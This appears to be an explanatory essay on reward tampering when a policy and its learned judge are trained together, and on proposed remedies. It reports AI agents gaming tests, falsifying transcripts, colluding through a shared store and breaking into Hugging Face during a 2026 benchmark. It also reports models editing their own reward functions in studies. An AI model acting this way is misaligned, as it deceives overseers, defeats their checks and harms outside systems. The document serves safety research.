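In co-training, the judge learns largely from the policy's own answers, so the policy influences the judge even without planning to. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of answers, and half of the policy's answers contain padding. About 500 pairs then set a padded answer against an unpadded one, and the judge can learn from the labels that padding is bad. If 99% of answers contain padding, only about 20 pairs do. Even if every label is correct, the judge then learns much less about padding. Engineers can reduce the problem by adding older answers or answers from another model to the comparisons.

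An agent can also have an incentive to steer what the reward function learns. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and then adopts the answer as its goal. In their simulation, success as a banker gives a reward of 10, success as a doctor gives 1, and each step subtracts 0.1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns to ask the mother, even though it already knows her answer, because banking becomes its goal only if it asks.

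If both parents would say "doctor", the child learns to ask neither. Its goal then stays an even mixture of the two careers, and going straight for the banker's money is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9.$$

By the parents' standard, this choice scores −0.1, while becoming a doctor would have scored 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, the agent can almost certainly steer it. But co-training is attractive mainly because the judge can be corrected during training.

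Because ordinary GRPO does not create this incentive directly, the padding problem is probably the more immediate one for current language models.

### Removing the incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues analyse ways to remove the incentive to tamper. One is to have the agent score every plan with its current reward function, including the parts that come after the function has changed. In the grid example, flipping the value of rocks and pushing everything in would then score −2, because the current function still counts rocks as bad. Pushing in only the diamond scores 1, so the robot has no reason to flip the value.

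This can lead an agent to try to prevent a correction that it expects to change its later behaviour, since the new behaviour would score badly by its current standard. If the robot started with the wrong values, it would avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a version that plans as if it will always pursue its current goal. It has no reason to avoid or seek out the user, but until a correction arrives, it may push rocks where it can't retrieve them.

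The guarantee has two conditions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, a condition that would fail if other agents could read the function and respond to it. The reward must also depend on the state of the world, not on the reward function's own settings.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested the idea on a similar grid. An ordinary agent learned to change the reward rule and collected rocks. The agent that used the current rule received less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds. The researchers expected the method to be harder to apply to algorithms that don't predict the consequences of actions, and GRPO is one such algorithm.

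Another approach is to make reward learning uninfluenceable, so that the agent can't change its own goal. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions. An agent told to maximise the reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. An agent told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own. If the agent is told to maximise the reward the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a new message.

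The last instruction requires the agent to predict what would have happened without it, which may take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made in that imagined case. Alternatively, the agent can treat the user's wishes as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about them. Designers must then specify how feedback, including feedback the agent has distorted, relates to those wishes, and the agent can't learn this relationship from the data. Either kind of agent still has a reason to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might interrogate the user by force.

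*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a method closer to ordinary training. The agent chooses two actions independently from the same policy, takes one, and asks its supervisor to score the other. Training uses only that score.

Suppose useful work deserves a score of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 10 to the supervisor's score. Ordinary training gives the button press 10 and the work 1. With the new method, if the agent presses the button half the time, work averages 1 + 5 = 6 and pressing the button averages 0 + 5 = 5. Work still scores one point higher, even if the supervisor doesn't know the button affects the scores.

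In a simulated 3D world, standard agents tampered, while agents trained with this method avoided tampering and still performed the task well. But the guarantee holds only if tampering raises every score by the same amount. An agent that could raise only the scores of bad actions would still benefit from tampering. The supervisor must also be able to judge the long-term effects of actions the agent has not taken, which would be difficult for a long programming task.

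### Comparing these remedies with isolation and freezing

Engineers can also try to prevent the policy from accessing the judge, or freeze the judge as Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016. The table compares these measures with the remedies of Everitt and colleagues, assuming the conditions for each remedy hold.

| Measure | Overwriting the judge | Distorting its training data | Falsifying its inputs |
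|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the judge | No protection | Prevents further distortion | No protection |
| Isolate the judge, labels and logs | Works until the policy finds a way in | Protects the labels, but the policy still supplies the answers | Works until the policy finds a way in |
| Score plans by the current reward function | Removes the incentive | Removes the incentive | Needs another remedy |
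| Make reward learning uninfluenceable | Removes the incentive | Removes the incentive | Needs another remedy |

To deal with false inputs, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. A robot that has taped pictures to its camera may still know that the goal area is empty. The judge would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent could game it by having beliefs that the judge misreads.

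Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation will keep working, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. Their remedies don't depend on isolation, but the experiments described above tested them only in small grids and a simulated 3D world. None of the remedies corrects a judge that is simply wrong, so a policy can still exploit the judge's errors. Isolation is still useful alongside other defences, and engineers training language models can use it now.

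### From flattery to editing the reward code

Denison and colleagues (2024) investigated whether language models that learn easy forms of gaming go on to tamper with their reward. They trained models on increasingly serious kinds of gaming, beginning with telling users what they wanted to hear and ending with falsifying a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then tested the models on a task they had not trained on, which gave each model the chance to edit its own reward function. Some models did edit it. These models had been trained only to be helpful, without the usual training in honesty and avoiding harm. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment and reports a small-scale repeat of it.

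McKee-Reid and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, which had received that training. At each stage, they fine-tuned the model on its high-scoring attempts. When the model had only one attempt at each task, it never edited its reward function, and two of the three runs ended early because it produced too few high-scoring examples. In another three runs, the model could see its score, reflect and try again, up to five times. It later edited its reward function in two of those runs, though very rarely.

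Reflection also led to gaming without any fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 single attempts at the harder of the two checklist tasks, but did so in 2% of cases when it could reflect and retry. The rate reached 97% for more capable models. On the final task, neither of the two models tested edited its reward function through reflection alone.

Only gaming could earn a high score on these tasks, so every fine-tuning example showed gaming. Such examples would probably make up a small share of ordinary training data. The experiments therefore show that gaming can generalise to tampering, but not how often it would.

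### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

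*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation METR and a Redwood Research colleague, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged messages through a shared software store. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed that a language model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, and a calculated flag would have passed.

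The agents therefore looked for ways to satisfy or corrupt a judge that did not exist. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their transcripts and interfere with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these attempts. About 700 agents joined it, looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

METR judged that the agents carried out the attack mainly to understand the scorer, not to steal answers, whereas OpenAI describes them as trying to find solutions. METR's explanation fits the fact that many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. However, METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

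About 7% of those transcripts contained falsified results, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had arranged for something else to happen. This is input tampering, though METR saw only small tests of the technique. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive, which is hard to reconcile with the false results METR found in transcripts OpenAI supplied.

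The incident involved no learned judge, and OpenAI was testing the agents, not training them, so it can't show how well a learned judge would resist tampering during training. It does suggest how agents may respond when they expect a strict judge. The check they imagined discouraged them from submitting flags they had calculated, as a good judge should. But honest work couldn't succeed on an impossible task, so many agents turned to falsifying the evidence.

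Earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the library, copied the code and received a reward. The copy would have earned that reward even if the two programs had been compared more accurately. To catch this, a judge would have needed a reliable record of how the agent obtained the code. OpenAI found that such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model behind most of the attack.

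The break-in also gives reason to doubt isolation, although OpenAI's barriers had known problems. Agents had gained administrator access to the shared software store in June, and staff who investigated an alert that month decided not to stop the tests. OpenAI took the store offline on July 5, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had begun to exploit another weakness. OpenAI has since removed the store from that research environment.
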